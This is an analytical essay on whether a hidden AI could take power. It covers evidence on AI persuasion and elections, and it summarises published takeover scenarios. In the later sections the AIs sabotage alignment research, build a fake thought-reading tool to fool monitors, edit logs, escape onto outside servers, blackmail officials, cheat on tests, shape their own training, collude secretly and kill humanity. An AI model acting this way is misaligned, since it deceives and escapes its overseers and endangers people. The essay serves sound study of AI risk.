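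The European Union has kept its registers of company owners but limited who can see them. A 2018 directive required member states to open them to everybody, until the EU's highest court ruled in November 2022 that this violated the owners' privacy. Rules agreed in 2024 let journalists and campaigners who work on financial crime get access because they have a legitimate interest. Member states had until July 2026 to put this part into law.

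These rules were all written without AI in mind, and they define a beneficial owner as a human being. If a man really owns a company but follows an AI's advice in everything, officials will find nothing false in a register that names him, although he decides nothing. The Omegas' companies would be easier to expose, because their papers have to hide the people who own them.

### What would a company as big as Disney show?

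The Omegas' film company would be harder to overlook than a small company, because it takes in nearly as much as Netflix, which had revenue of about $39 billion in 2024 and some 14,000 employees.

Tax inspectors would probably be the first to notice something. The company has to pay its supposed independent producers, or its accounts will contradict its cover story. An inspector in India would then find a start-up in Tiruchchirappalli with an enormous income from films, whose staff are marketers and administrators. Large multinational groups also have to report their revenue, profits, taxes and number of employees in each country, and tax authorities share these reports. Huge profits in an office with few staff are a classic warning sign of tax avoidance. The inspector would suspect that rather than a superintelligence, but would still have reason to ask who made the films.

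Auditors are less of a threat, because they mainly check whether the accounts are accurate, and the Omegas' income is real. In the United States, a private company with few shareholders doesn't usually have to publish its accounts. Even a company as large as Cargill, a food and grain trader with revenue of about $160 billion in 2024, can stay private, although it's public knowledge which families own it. The EU, by contrast, requires large private companies to have an audit and publish their accounts.

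A careful paper trail can mislead auditors for years. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. The Financial Times had been publishing doubts about its accounts since 2015, and in 2019 Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Reporters found what the auditors had missed, but Wirecard carried on for five years after the first doubts were published, longer than the two years or so that the Omegas need before their channels begin serious persuasion.

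Banks would see the payments between the companies and might report them as suspicious. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in 2023, so a single report can easily go unread. But for the AI to stay hidden, several banks would each have to miss the pattern or see only a small part of it.

Competitors would investigate more closely than any official. A studio losing its audience would try to hire the people behind the new films and discover that no animator anywhere had worked on them. In 2026 the obvious guess would be AI, which would hardly be a scandal. The Omegas could drop part of their cover story and admit that they use AI. They would only have to hide how good it is, but that is harder when rivals can try the best public models and fail to get similar results.

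The Omegas' technology companies would also have trouble protecting their inventions. In 2022, an American appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only a human can be named as the inventor on a patent. If the Omegas named their engineers as the inventors of the new battery, a rival challenging the patent could have the engineers questioned under oath about how they thought of it. The engineers would have to say that the idea came in a report from another site. If the Omegas took out no patents, competitors could buy the battery, take it apart and copy it.

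Buying up news channels would raise more questions. Competition authorities review large takeovers and ask who ultimately controls the buyer, and since August 2025 a European law has required news outlets to publish their beneficial owners. The Omegas want their channels to seem to have different owners, so they need a different believable billionaire as the apparent owner of each one. Rival newsrooms would want to know where the money came from, even before any employee talked.

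## Could media controlled by an AI decide elections?

Even if the Omegas got past the regulators and owned the world's most trusted news channels, they would still have to win elections. Tegmark assumes in his story that an AI can produce very persuasive material, that most voters will see it, and that the effect will last until they vote. Experiments now strongly support the claim about persuasion. The evidence on reaching voters and changing election results is weaker, and most of it comes from ordinary campaigns and television.

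### Nine minutes with a chatbot

A persuasion effect is the average change in opinion or vote that a message causes, usually given in percentage points. To measure it, researchers compare people who got the message with similar people who didn't. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the AI, they moved opinion by 9.4 points.

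Models were most persuasive when researchers told them to use facts and evidence. These models moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values worked less well than the instruction just to be persuasive.

Training affected persuasiveness more than size did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably equally large, differed by 3.5 points, while the researchers expect ten times as much computing power to add only 1.6 points. A model small enough for a laptop also became as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when a second model picked the best of at least 12 draft replies, so persuasion at this level doesn't require anything like Prometheus.

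Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This helps Tegmark's plan, because a television channel apparently loses little persuasive power by showing everyone the same thing.

A media channel may also be less persuasive than a chatbot because it can't reply to its audience. In the British experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model, though the text alone still moved opinion by about 7 points. But Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) also found, in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, that AI-written text can shift views even on divisive American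 policies such as an assault weapons ban.

### Changing a vote

Voters' choice of candidate is harder to change than their opinions on policy. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans chat with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that 2,306 people took part, about two months before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. According to Polskie Radio, these effects were about four times as large as those of video advertisements in the previous two presidential elections.

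The same team found bigger effects in Canada and Poland, where supporters of the other side moved by up to 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that effects reached double digits in Massachusetts on a ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs. Americans had known Trump for years and had strong party loyalties, but few probably had settled opinions about psychedelics.

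A shift on the scale doesn't necessarily change a vote, since someone who moves from 20 to 24 in support for Harris still votes for Trump. David Rand, a senior author of both this work and the British experiments, said in The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about one in 25 Americans changed how they said they would vote, as did about one in ten Canadians and Poles. He cautioned that intentions aren't the same as votes. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so hidden persuasion might work better or worse.

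### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion, using four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments measured how far people's opinions on British policies moved.

| Who did the persuading | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
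| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The debaters voted on which issues to argue, got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI and looked at what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, no one, including the debaters, reliably beat the AI's average.

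The AI seems to have won by writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

This limits how far the result applies to newspapers and television. A human journalist can spend a week on an article, and readers see the same number of words whoever wrote it. The experiments are good evidence that an AI could write as persuasively as very skilled people, but most of its advantage over them may exist only in live conversation. Prometheus would have other advantages, such as finding stories faster than any newsroom.

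In the fourth experiment, people had £1 of real money that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. The AI tried to persuade some of them to donate, and canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years tried to persuade others. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

### False claims and fading effects

An AI can persuade people without telling the truth, but lying doesn't seem to help it much. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the AIs' claims as accurate. The most persuasive methods also produced more errors. When the newer GPT-4o packed its messages with factual claims, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. But when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

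Participants in the 2026 experiments could barely tell when their partner was wrong, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. A hidden ruler would therefore gain little from lying, so the Omegas' reliance on true stories makes sense.

Most of the effect fades. In Britain, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month, and about a third remained in the American election experiment. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

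### Why campaigns usually fail

Real campaigns have to compete with everything else that voters hear. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, in which a national organisation sent canvassers to people's doors. Their best estimate is that letters, phone calls and visits have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. They had less evidence on television and online advertising, but their best guess was also zero.

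One explanation for why campaigns persuade so few voters in general elections is that, by election day, people have heard the arguments they care about and most of them vote by the party label on the ballot. Contact many months earlier can change what people say in a survey, but the effect disappears before the election. Campaigns do better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party.

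Kalla and Broockman also found an exception, in which the organisation ran early experiments to learn which voters would respond and then concentrated on those voters. In one state, according to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting. Few campaigns can afford such experiments, but an AI that talked to millions of people could run them all the time. It might still find nobody to persuade, because the method worked only in some elections.

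Television can do more than a canvasser, probably because people watch it for hours every week. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared neighbouring towns whose cable companies added the conservative channel in different years after 1996, for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 where Fox News was available. The towns that got the channel had shown no such extra gain in elections before it existed.

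Only about 35% of households could get Fox News in 2000, so it raised the Republican share of the national vote by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 200,000 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan think the channel was probably decisive.

Fox News's effect on votes may have grown as the channel did. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used the fact that people watch a channel more when it has a low channel number. They estimated that without Fox News, the Republican vote share would have been about half a percentage point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. The 2008 figure depends heavily on their model of how viewers choose channels, but it suggests that studies of single conversations could miss the effects of years of viewing.

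### Finding an audience

The main obstacle to reaching voters with a chatbot is that few people want to spend ten minutes arguing about politics with one unless someone pays them. Cost is a smaller problem. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that winning one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, including the cost of getting people to chat, compared with $100 for a traditional campaign. It also concludes that campaigns can expand their traditional methods much more easily than chatbot conversations.

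Covert operations have had the same trouble. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run about 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote for the personas and decided when each should like, share or comment. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no post went viral. The operators seemed content with this. They had the personas push fairly moderate views over a long time, which is closer to the Omegas' method than to ordinary propaganda.

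OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a probably Russian operation that posted in German around the 2025 federal election and supported the far-right AfD. It had about 27,000 followers on X and fewer than 2,000 on Telegram, and some of those followers may have been fake. Ben Nimmo, who investigated such operations for OpenAI, said that AI hadn't generally brought them more engagement. By 2026, political campaigns and covert operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues.

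An AI can be more persuasive where people have come to argue. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where members award a point to anyone who persuades them. The comments earned more than 100 points. In some of them, the AI posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Members learned of the experiment only after the researchers told the moderators. The forum attracts people who are open to changing their minds, so the same comments would probably persuade fewer people elsewhere.

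Russia's Pravda network may be able to reach people through chatbots even if few visit its sites. It automatically republishes propaganda in dozens of languages and put out some 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of tests, although its English site had only about 1,000 visitors a month. A later study, *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), found that only 8% of chatbots' answers referred to the network, mostly on topics that better sources hadn't covered.

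Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect covert operations to improve. The paper's 22 authors include Nick Bostrom and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. It describes swarms of AI agents that join online communities, copy how people there behave and coordinate without human help. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* identifies false consensus as the main danger, because people change their views partly to fit what everyone else seems to think.

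If 15 AI personas joined a local forum over a year and supported a proposal that 18 members support and 22 oppose, the forum would appear to favour it by 33 to 22, although nobody had changed their mind. Real members might then start to keep quiet or follow the apparent majority. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for statistically unlikely agreement. This would work best against a carelessly run swarm of personas. They warn about what such systems could do but report no measured effect on an election.

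A company whose chatbot people already use would have the least trouble finding an audience to persuade. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. An AI that controlled such a chatbot wouldn't need to set up fake accounts or buy a television channel, and any one user would find it hard to notice a slight political bias spread across millions of answers.

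### How many votes would change?

Suppose 20% of voters talk to an AI, 3% of those switch to its candidate, and half of the voters who switch change back before election day. Then 0.2 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.003, so 0.3% of all voters end up switching. The margin moves by 0.6 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

A shift of that size would have been enough to reverse Colombia's 2016 referendum, in which voters rejected a peace agreement by 0.4 points, and Peru's 2021 presidential election, which Pedro Castillo won by about 0.25. In the United States in 2020, it would have given Donald Trump Arizona and Georgia, but Joe Biden would have narrowly kept Wisconsin, which he won by 0.63 points, and with it the presidency. It would not have changed the result of the Brexit referendum, which was decided by 3.8 points, or Poland's 2025 presidential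 election, which was decided by 1.8.

The table repeats the calculation with measured values. The numbers of people who switch come from Rand. For reach, the table uses the audience Fox News had by about 2000. 17.3% of people recalled watching it in the past week, but only 3.5% of a smaller sample watched for at least half an hour at a stretch. The share of the effect that lasts is either a third, as in America after a month, or 14%, as in Britain after five to ten months.

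| Conversation | Switch | Reach | Effect that lasts | Voters who switch | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 3% | 20% | 50% | 0.30% | 0.60 points |
| American rate, wide audience | 4% | 17.3% | 33% | 0.23% | 0.46 points |
| American rate, wide audience, months before the vote | 4% | 17.3% | 14% | 0.10% | 0.19 points |
| American rate, narrow audience | 4% | 3.5% | 33% | 0.05% | 0.09 points |
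| Canadian and Polish rate, wide audience | 10% | 17.3% | 33% | 0.58% | 1.15 points |
| Canadian and Polish rate, narrow audience | 10% | 3.5% | 33% | 0.12% | 0.23 points |

These figures are rough, because they assume that changes in votes fade as fast as changes in opinion, and that Canadians and Poles forget at the same rate as Americans. They also assume that only one side has the AI. If both sides had an equally good one, most of the effect would cancel out, much as competition would have ruined the Omegas' business. Still, the second row is close to the effect of Fox News, which was 0.15 to 0.2 points of vote share, or 0.3 to 0.4 points of margin.

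An AI with a large audience could plausibly decide a close election, but conversations like these couldn't produce the landslides in Tegmark's story. Even if every voter had one and a third of the effect lasted, the margin would move by less than 3 points at the American rate and less than 7 at the Canadian and Polish rate. The Omegas would need the effects of repeated exposure to add up, or some method besides persuasion.

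Kalla and Broockman point out that their finding doesn't cover what happens when a candidate changes position or gets better coverage. Prometheus also chooses the candidates and policies, and the Omegas' companies provide real jobs and services before the vote. Voters who back a party because their lives have improved are right about the improvement, though they may be wrong about who caused it.

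### Does it pay to earn trust first?

Silvio Berlusconi got into Italian politics by a similar route. His television channels began in the 1980s with entertainment and for years had no proper news. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), compared places that received the channels early with similar places that got them later. His party did about one percentage point better in the early places in 1994, when he first became prime minister, and the difference lasted for five elections. The effect was small, but it came from programmes that weren't about politics.

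Buying a trusted channel and then changing its coverage can also work. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain studied American local stations that the conservative Sinclair Broadcast Group bought in 2017. The stations' coverage became more focused on national politics and moved to the right, but they lost only a few viewers. People seem to stay with a familiar news programme out of habit.

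A chatbot is also more persuasive when it looks neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's mistaken beliefs about economics when researchers had first described it to them as politically biased. Fox News persuaded viewers even though many of them knew about its slant, so an outlet whose slant nobody suspected might persuade more of them.

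The Omegas' most useful idea may be to run a channel for each side. Kalla and Broockman blame party loyalty for the failure of most campaigns, but loyal voters also take their opinions from their own side. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy, and those Republicans became more likely to support it. An owner who could influence the people each side trusts could move both parties' voters in the same direction without asking anyone to switch parties.

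Rival outlets weaken an AI's power to decide elections through the media it controls. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News had less effect in towns with more cable channels. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), Broockman and Kalla describe paying regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for a month in September 2020. The viewers learned about events that Fox had largely ignored, and some of their opinions changed. Most of the changes faded after they went back to Fox. One independent competitor can therefore reveal what a channel leaves out, but only to people who keep watching the competitor.

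This is why the Omegas have to drive rival newsrooms out of business rather than just outperform them. Ownership rules exist partly to prevent that. In 2004, Congress barred any one company from owning broadcast stations that reach more than 39% of American households. The limit doesn't apply to cable channels or websites, and the Omegas could use their false owners to get round it for broadcast stations. But if anyone discovered even one of those false owners, the Omegas could lose their licences and the trust they had spent years earning.

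For an AI that rules in secret, a victory that draws suspicion can also be worse than a defeat. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. It's unclear how many votes the campaign brought him, but the authorities barred him from the new election in 2025. The AI would be safer shifting a small share of votes in close races, where a win for either side would be unsurprising.

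## How does an AI capture a government in the scenarios written since 2025?

In most of the takeover scenarios that AI researchers have published since 2025, officials keep their jobs and the AI gains power by becoming the adviser they rely on. An AI that advises every politician has little need to decide who wins an election. The race ending of *AI 2027* (April 2025) is the most detailed of these scenarios, and three later stories change some of its assumptions.

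### The memo and the vote

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, does most of the company's research. About 300,000 copies run at roughly 50 times human thinking speed and make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. An older system, Agent-3, tests Agent-4 and finds two odd things.

When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some research on alignment, the work of giving AIs the goals their developers intend. Noise should make them worse, but the result would make sense if Agent-4 had been sabotaging that research and the noise disrupted the sabotage. Probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, also show copies of Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when their tasks give them no reason to. But probes produce false alarms, so OpenBrain's safety team strongly suspects Agent-4 but has no proof.

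The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The slowdown ending branches off here.

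In *AI 2027*, publicity does the AI less harm than one might expect, because the government responds by setting up a committee and can then say that somebody is in charge. OpenBrain edits Agent-4's written rules and retrains it slightly until the warning signs disappear, but its goals stay the same. No AI has needed to engage in politics up to this point, because six people looked at inconclusive evidence and decided that stopping would do too much harm.

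### An adviser in every office

Agent-4's main job is to design its successor, Agent-5, and the only goal it gives Agent-5 is to make the world safe for Agent-4. When people ask about the research, Agent-4 makes its explanations needlessly confusing, because a clear account might help them control it.

Agent-5 then has to reassure the committee, so it builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to the scenario. People trust the tool because it gives correct results in every test case, but it falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The older AIs are still supposed to monitor Agent-5. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5 and few managers would pay extra for a less capable system.

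By December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly. It joins video calls as a charming avatar and works like an excellent employee, but 100 times faster. Some officials refuse to use it on principle, and colleagues call them Luddites. Others who hold out for more ordinary reasons are called dinosaurs. Both groups lose out to rivals who use it, so even an official who distrusts Agent-5 may start using it for fear of falling behind a competitor.

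Agent-5 gains influence partly by trading favours. It might tell an official that a certain senator cares about some policy and would probably support the administration's plans if officials worked with her. Human lobbyists do the same, but Agent-5 may be advising the senator too, in which case both sides learn what the other wants from the same source. It doesn't have to deceive anyone, because both sides get something. It only has to suggest the deals that suit it a little more often than other deals. The copies that handle classified material are meant to keep it to themselves, but Agent-5 has built in hidden ways for them to pass on anything useful.

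Agent-5 mostly obeys the law. It might blackmail a stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. Its critics can point out that it plays down arguments against its own interests, but this is weak evidence of a plot. The public also remembers that earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons and stock market crashes never came true.

### Would an ordinary lobbyist's skills be enough?

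Kokotajlo and colleagues write in *AI 2027* that their story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as "a typical corporate lobbyist". They think a superintelligence might be able to talk anybody into anything, but they avoid claiming that it could.

This is a strong claim, and it doesn't require superhuman persuasion, the assumption that readers find hardest to accept. The experiments on persuasion found shifts of several points that mostly fade within months, far less than it would take to control a cabinet. Agent-5 relies instead on its position inside the government. Officials consult it all day and regard it as their own employee, whereas a human lobbyist has to ask for an appointment, and they know who pays him. Its advice is also very good on most subjects, so officials lose a lot by ignoring it.

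The claim covers only political skill, though. An AI with a lobbyist's technical ability could not have built the fake tool or hidden its goals from the monitors, and it would probably have been shelved again by November. Real lobbyists also face opposing lobbyists, but in this story nobody with similar access argues the other side. If several independent AIs were advising Congress, average political skill might achieve very little.

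The story assumes that senior officials would come to rely this heavily on an AI. Given that assumption, the lobbying is fairly believable, because much of it consists of telling busy people what they want to hear.

### Two warnings and a treaty

In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, after showing that it would always refuse malicious requests. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that this is true. An AI can therefore pass an honest test for misuse and still be dangerous in other ways.

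Only DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, understands what is going on, because it recognises its own strategy in Agent-5's behaviour. The two AIs secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 tells American generals that China is building terrifying drones and missiles, and DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders the same about America. Each country responds by building weapons, which helps to make the warnings true, and a general who checked would find real factories producing them.

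To build faster, both countries create special economic zones, where the government waives its usual rules and an AI plans production. Agent-5 directs the human workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this is possible because a modern car factory already makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. In their story, economic growth speeds up roughly 32 times, so an economy that used to double every 20 years would double in about seven and a half months.

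The zones matter more than any single piece of advice because they put Agent-5 in charge of factories, robots and weapons, with officials approving every step. People could probably still have switched it off at the end of 2027, but they can't once it has that control.

In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms race and replace both AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, whose intended goal is for everyone to flourish. International monitors can confirm that America swaps its chips, but the old AIs helped design Consensus-1, and it serves the old AIs' goals. Human leaders and managers keep their roles only for show.

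Consensus-1 waits, because it loses almost nothing from a short delay and could lose everything in a failed attack. By early 2030 its robots need the land where people live, and it easily gets permission to expand. A few months later it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

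### A man with secretly loyal AIs

In Alex Kastner's October 2025 scenario for the AI Futures Project, the AIs serve OpenBrain's chief executive. Kastner draws heavily on *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. The paper argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and civil servants, and that AIs could remove this check by doing those jobs.

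The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, lists three ways this could happen. AIs could be openly loyal to one leader, they could be secretly loyal, or a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems. The episode notes give a likelihood of 10% over the next 30 years. Secret loyalties can spread. If AIs build the next generation of AIs, a person who tampers with one system could control future systems, including those that armies buy.

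In Kastner's scenario, an AI company's chief executive uses a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs to identify, in July 2027, the safeguards that stand in his way. In August he claims to be investigating spies, and a few compliant employees give him the access he lacks without knowing what they are helping with. He has the monitors switched off, and copies of Agent-3 retrain the company's AIs on doctored data.

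Kastner mentions two other methods. The chief executive could edit the AI's internal rules so that it settles conflicts between them in his favour, and publish a summary that leaves out the change. He could also use subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to like owls, but only if both had started from the same base model. Lasting loyalty to one man is very different from a liking for owls, and Kastner doesn't claim that the method could produce it.

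The government soon creates its Oversight Committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, but too late to matter. When other members think about grabbing power, Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. In 2028 the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to give OpenBrain its American rivals' computers. The rival chief executives insist on testing Agent-5 with their own AIs, and Agent-5 cheats on the tests. The rivals still have doubts, but they are also envious, and officials attribute the doubts to that envy.

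Agent-5 then writes the chief executive's speeches, promotes good news about him on social media and sabotages his competitors at important moments. A friendly politician wins the presidency and appoints the chief executive as an adviser, who gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people. Chinese diplomats settle matters with him before the two presidents meet for the handshake. He could even become president without winning a national election, as Gerald Ford did in 1974. The vice president might resign over a scandal that Agent-5 had found or invented, the president would name the chief executive as a replacement, and then the president would have to leave office.

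### Can he trust them, and would nobody notice?

Kastner admits a tension between giving AIs the intended goals and being unable to check them. Both could be true, since a training method could work every time without anyone being able to prove it, or a company could have good tests but be too disorganised to run them. But the chief executive can't check the AIs' goals either. If he asks them whether they are loyal, they will say yes whether or not they are. Kastner hopes this will put people off trying.

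The plan also makes the problem worse. To keep their loyalty to the chief executive secret, the AIs must learn to evade monitors and pass hidden goals to their successors, and they can then use the same skills for goals of their own.

The team's guess of a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive becomes dictator applies only if no AI takes over. Someone who put the chance of an AI takeover at 50% would halve those figures, to between 1% and 10% overall. The guess also leaves out small groups, and Kastner says including them would raise it.

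One reader of the scenario objected that a slight bias in advice and social media couldn't shift power this far. Many ambitious people compete for the top jobs, and those who lose tend to notice foul play. The reader guessed that subtle manipulation might multiply a candidate's odds by ten at most, which would turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into 1 to 100. TikTok's Chinese owners, for example, probably couldn't have put a pro-Chinese candidate in the White House without anyone noticing. For a bigger effect, an AI would have to manipulate people fairly openly and then cover it up, which would leave more evidence.

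Kastner replied that the chief executive already has some power and prestige, and that Agent-5 knows what every important person wants and can influence them all at once. The reader accepted that an AI vastly better than humans at politics would probably succeed. That concession suggests that Kastner's story requires more political skill from the AI than the race ending of *AI 2027* does. Making one man supreme means that other people lose out at every step, while in the race ending Agent-5 leaves the politicians in their posts, so few of them have a reason to resist.

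Still, the losers in Kastner's story do notice. The rival chief executives are right about OpenBrain, but officials don't believe them because they have an obvious motive to complain. The objection works only if somebody without such a motive takes the losers seriously.

### Several AIs, one of them honest

Steven Veld published *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* on the AI Futures Project's blog in January 2026. In this scenario, Elaris Labs, one of OpenBrain's rivals, has an AI called Elara-3 that shares its developers' goals.

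Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to catch it and prepares an escape. It uses its control over much of the company's security to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy joins forces with DeepCent's AI. After the memo leaks, the president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 grows increasingly certain that Agent-4 is hostile, but Agent-4 has already edited its own logs and points out everything suspicious in Elara-3's. The human experts can't be sure which AI to believe. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because he won't run a system that is more likely than not to be misaligned.

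DeepCent decides to freeze its copies too, but before the shutdown is complete, Agent-4 sends itself to crypto-mining farms and cloud computers around the world. It then publishes itself online for anyone to run and writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, claiming that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It concedes that they have reason not to trust it, but says they should trust America even less. It also mentions to some leaders what it could do for them personally.

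America offers to share 15% of its AI computing power among countries that let inspectors search their data centres for Agent-4. More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, refuse and start giving Agent-4 minor tasks. It secretly helps criminals, then helps the police, and crime falls in countries that use it. As tension with America rises, many of these governments put Agent-4 in charge of drones and missiles.

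Agent-4 does this after the American government has publicly accused it. Its hosts knowingly accept the risk because they think the alternative is depending on Washington. They don't know that the Agent-4 in the next country and DeepCent's AI in Beijing are following the same plan as their own.

Competition between the AIs does change the ending. The two hostile AIs, Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI, estimate only a 10% chance of a successful takeover, so after failing to provoke a wider war they offer Elara-3 a deal. DeepCent's AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the rest for America and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, while the other two hide the bargain from their hosts. Humanity survives, but only the most senior American officials know what it has given up.

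In this scenario, one honest AI helps more than having several companies. If Elara-3 had been misaligned too, the three AIs could have made a deal at humanity's expense, as the two AIs do in *AI 2027*. Veld also assumes that alignment is slightly easier than in the earlier story. He thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into war, and he chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out.

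### Sable hides from its own maker

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell a different story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its AI, Sable, has no seat in government, and the company that made it, Galvanic, never suspects it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that they made the company fairly careful because, if it had been reckless, readers might have attributed Sable's success to cynicism about the industry.

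One night Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to solve mathematical problems. Sable reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English, and produces more than a trillion numbers that night. If each were worth one word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all. These figures are from the book, as quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video version of the story. Galvanic's alarms detect thoughts of escape only in the form they took in earlier models, so the alarms don't go off once Sable works out better ways to think and its thoughts change form.

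Sable knows that Galvanic will train it the next day to do more of whatever thinking solved the problems. So while it solves some of them, it keeps repeating the thoughts it wants its future versions to have. Galvanic's own training then strengthens both kinds of thinking, which installs Sable's plan. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but it doesn't because it wants to avoid attention.

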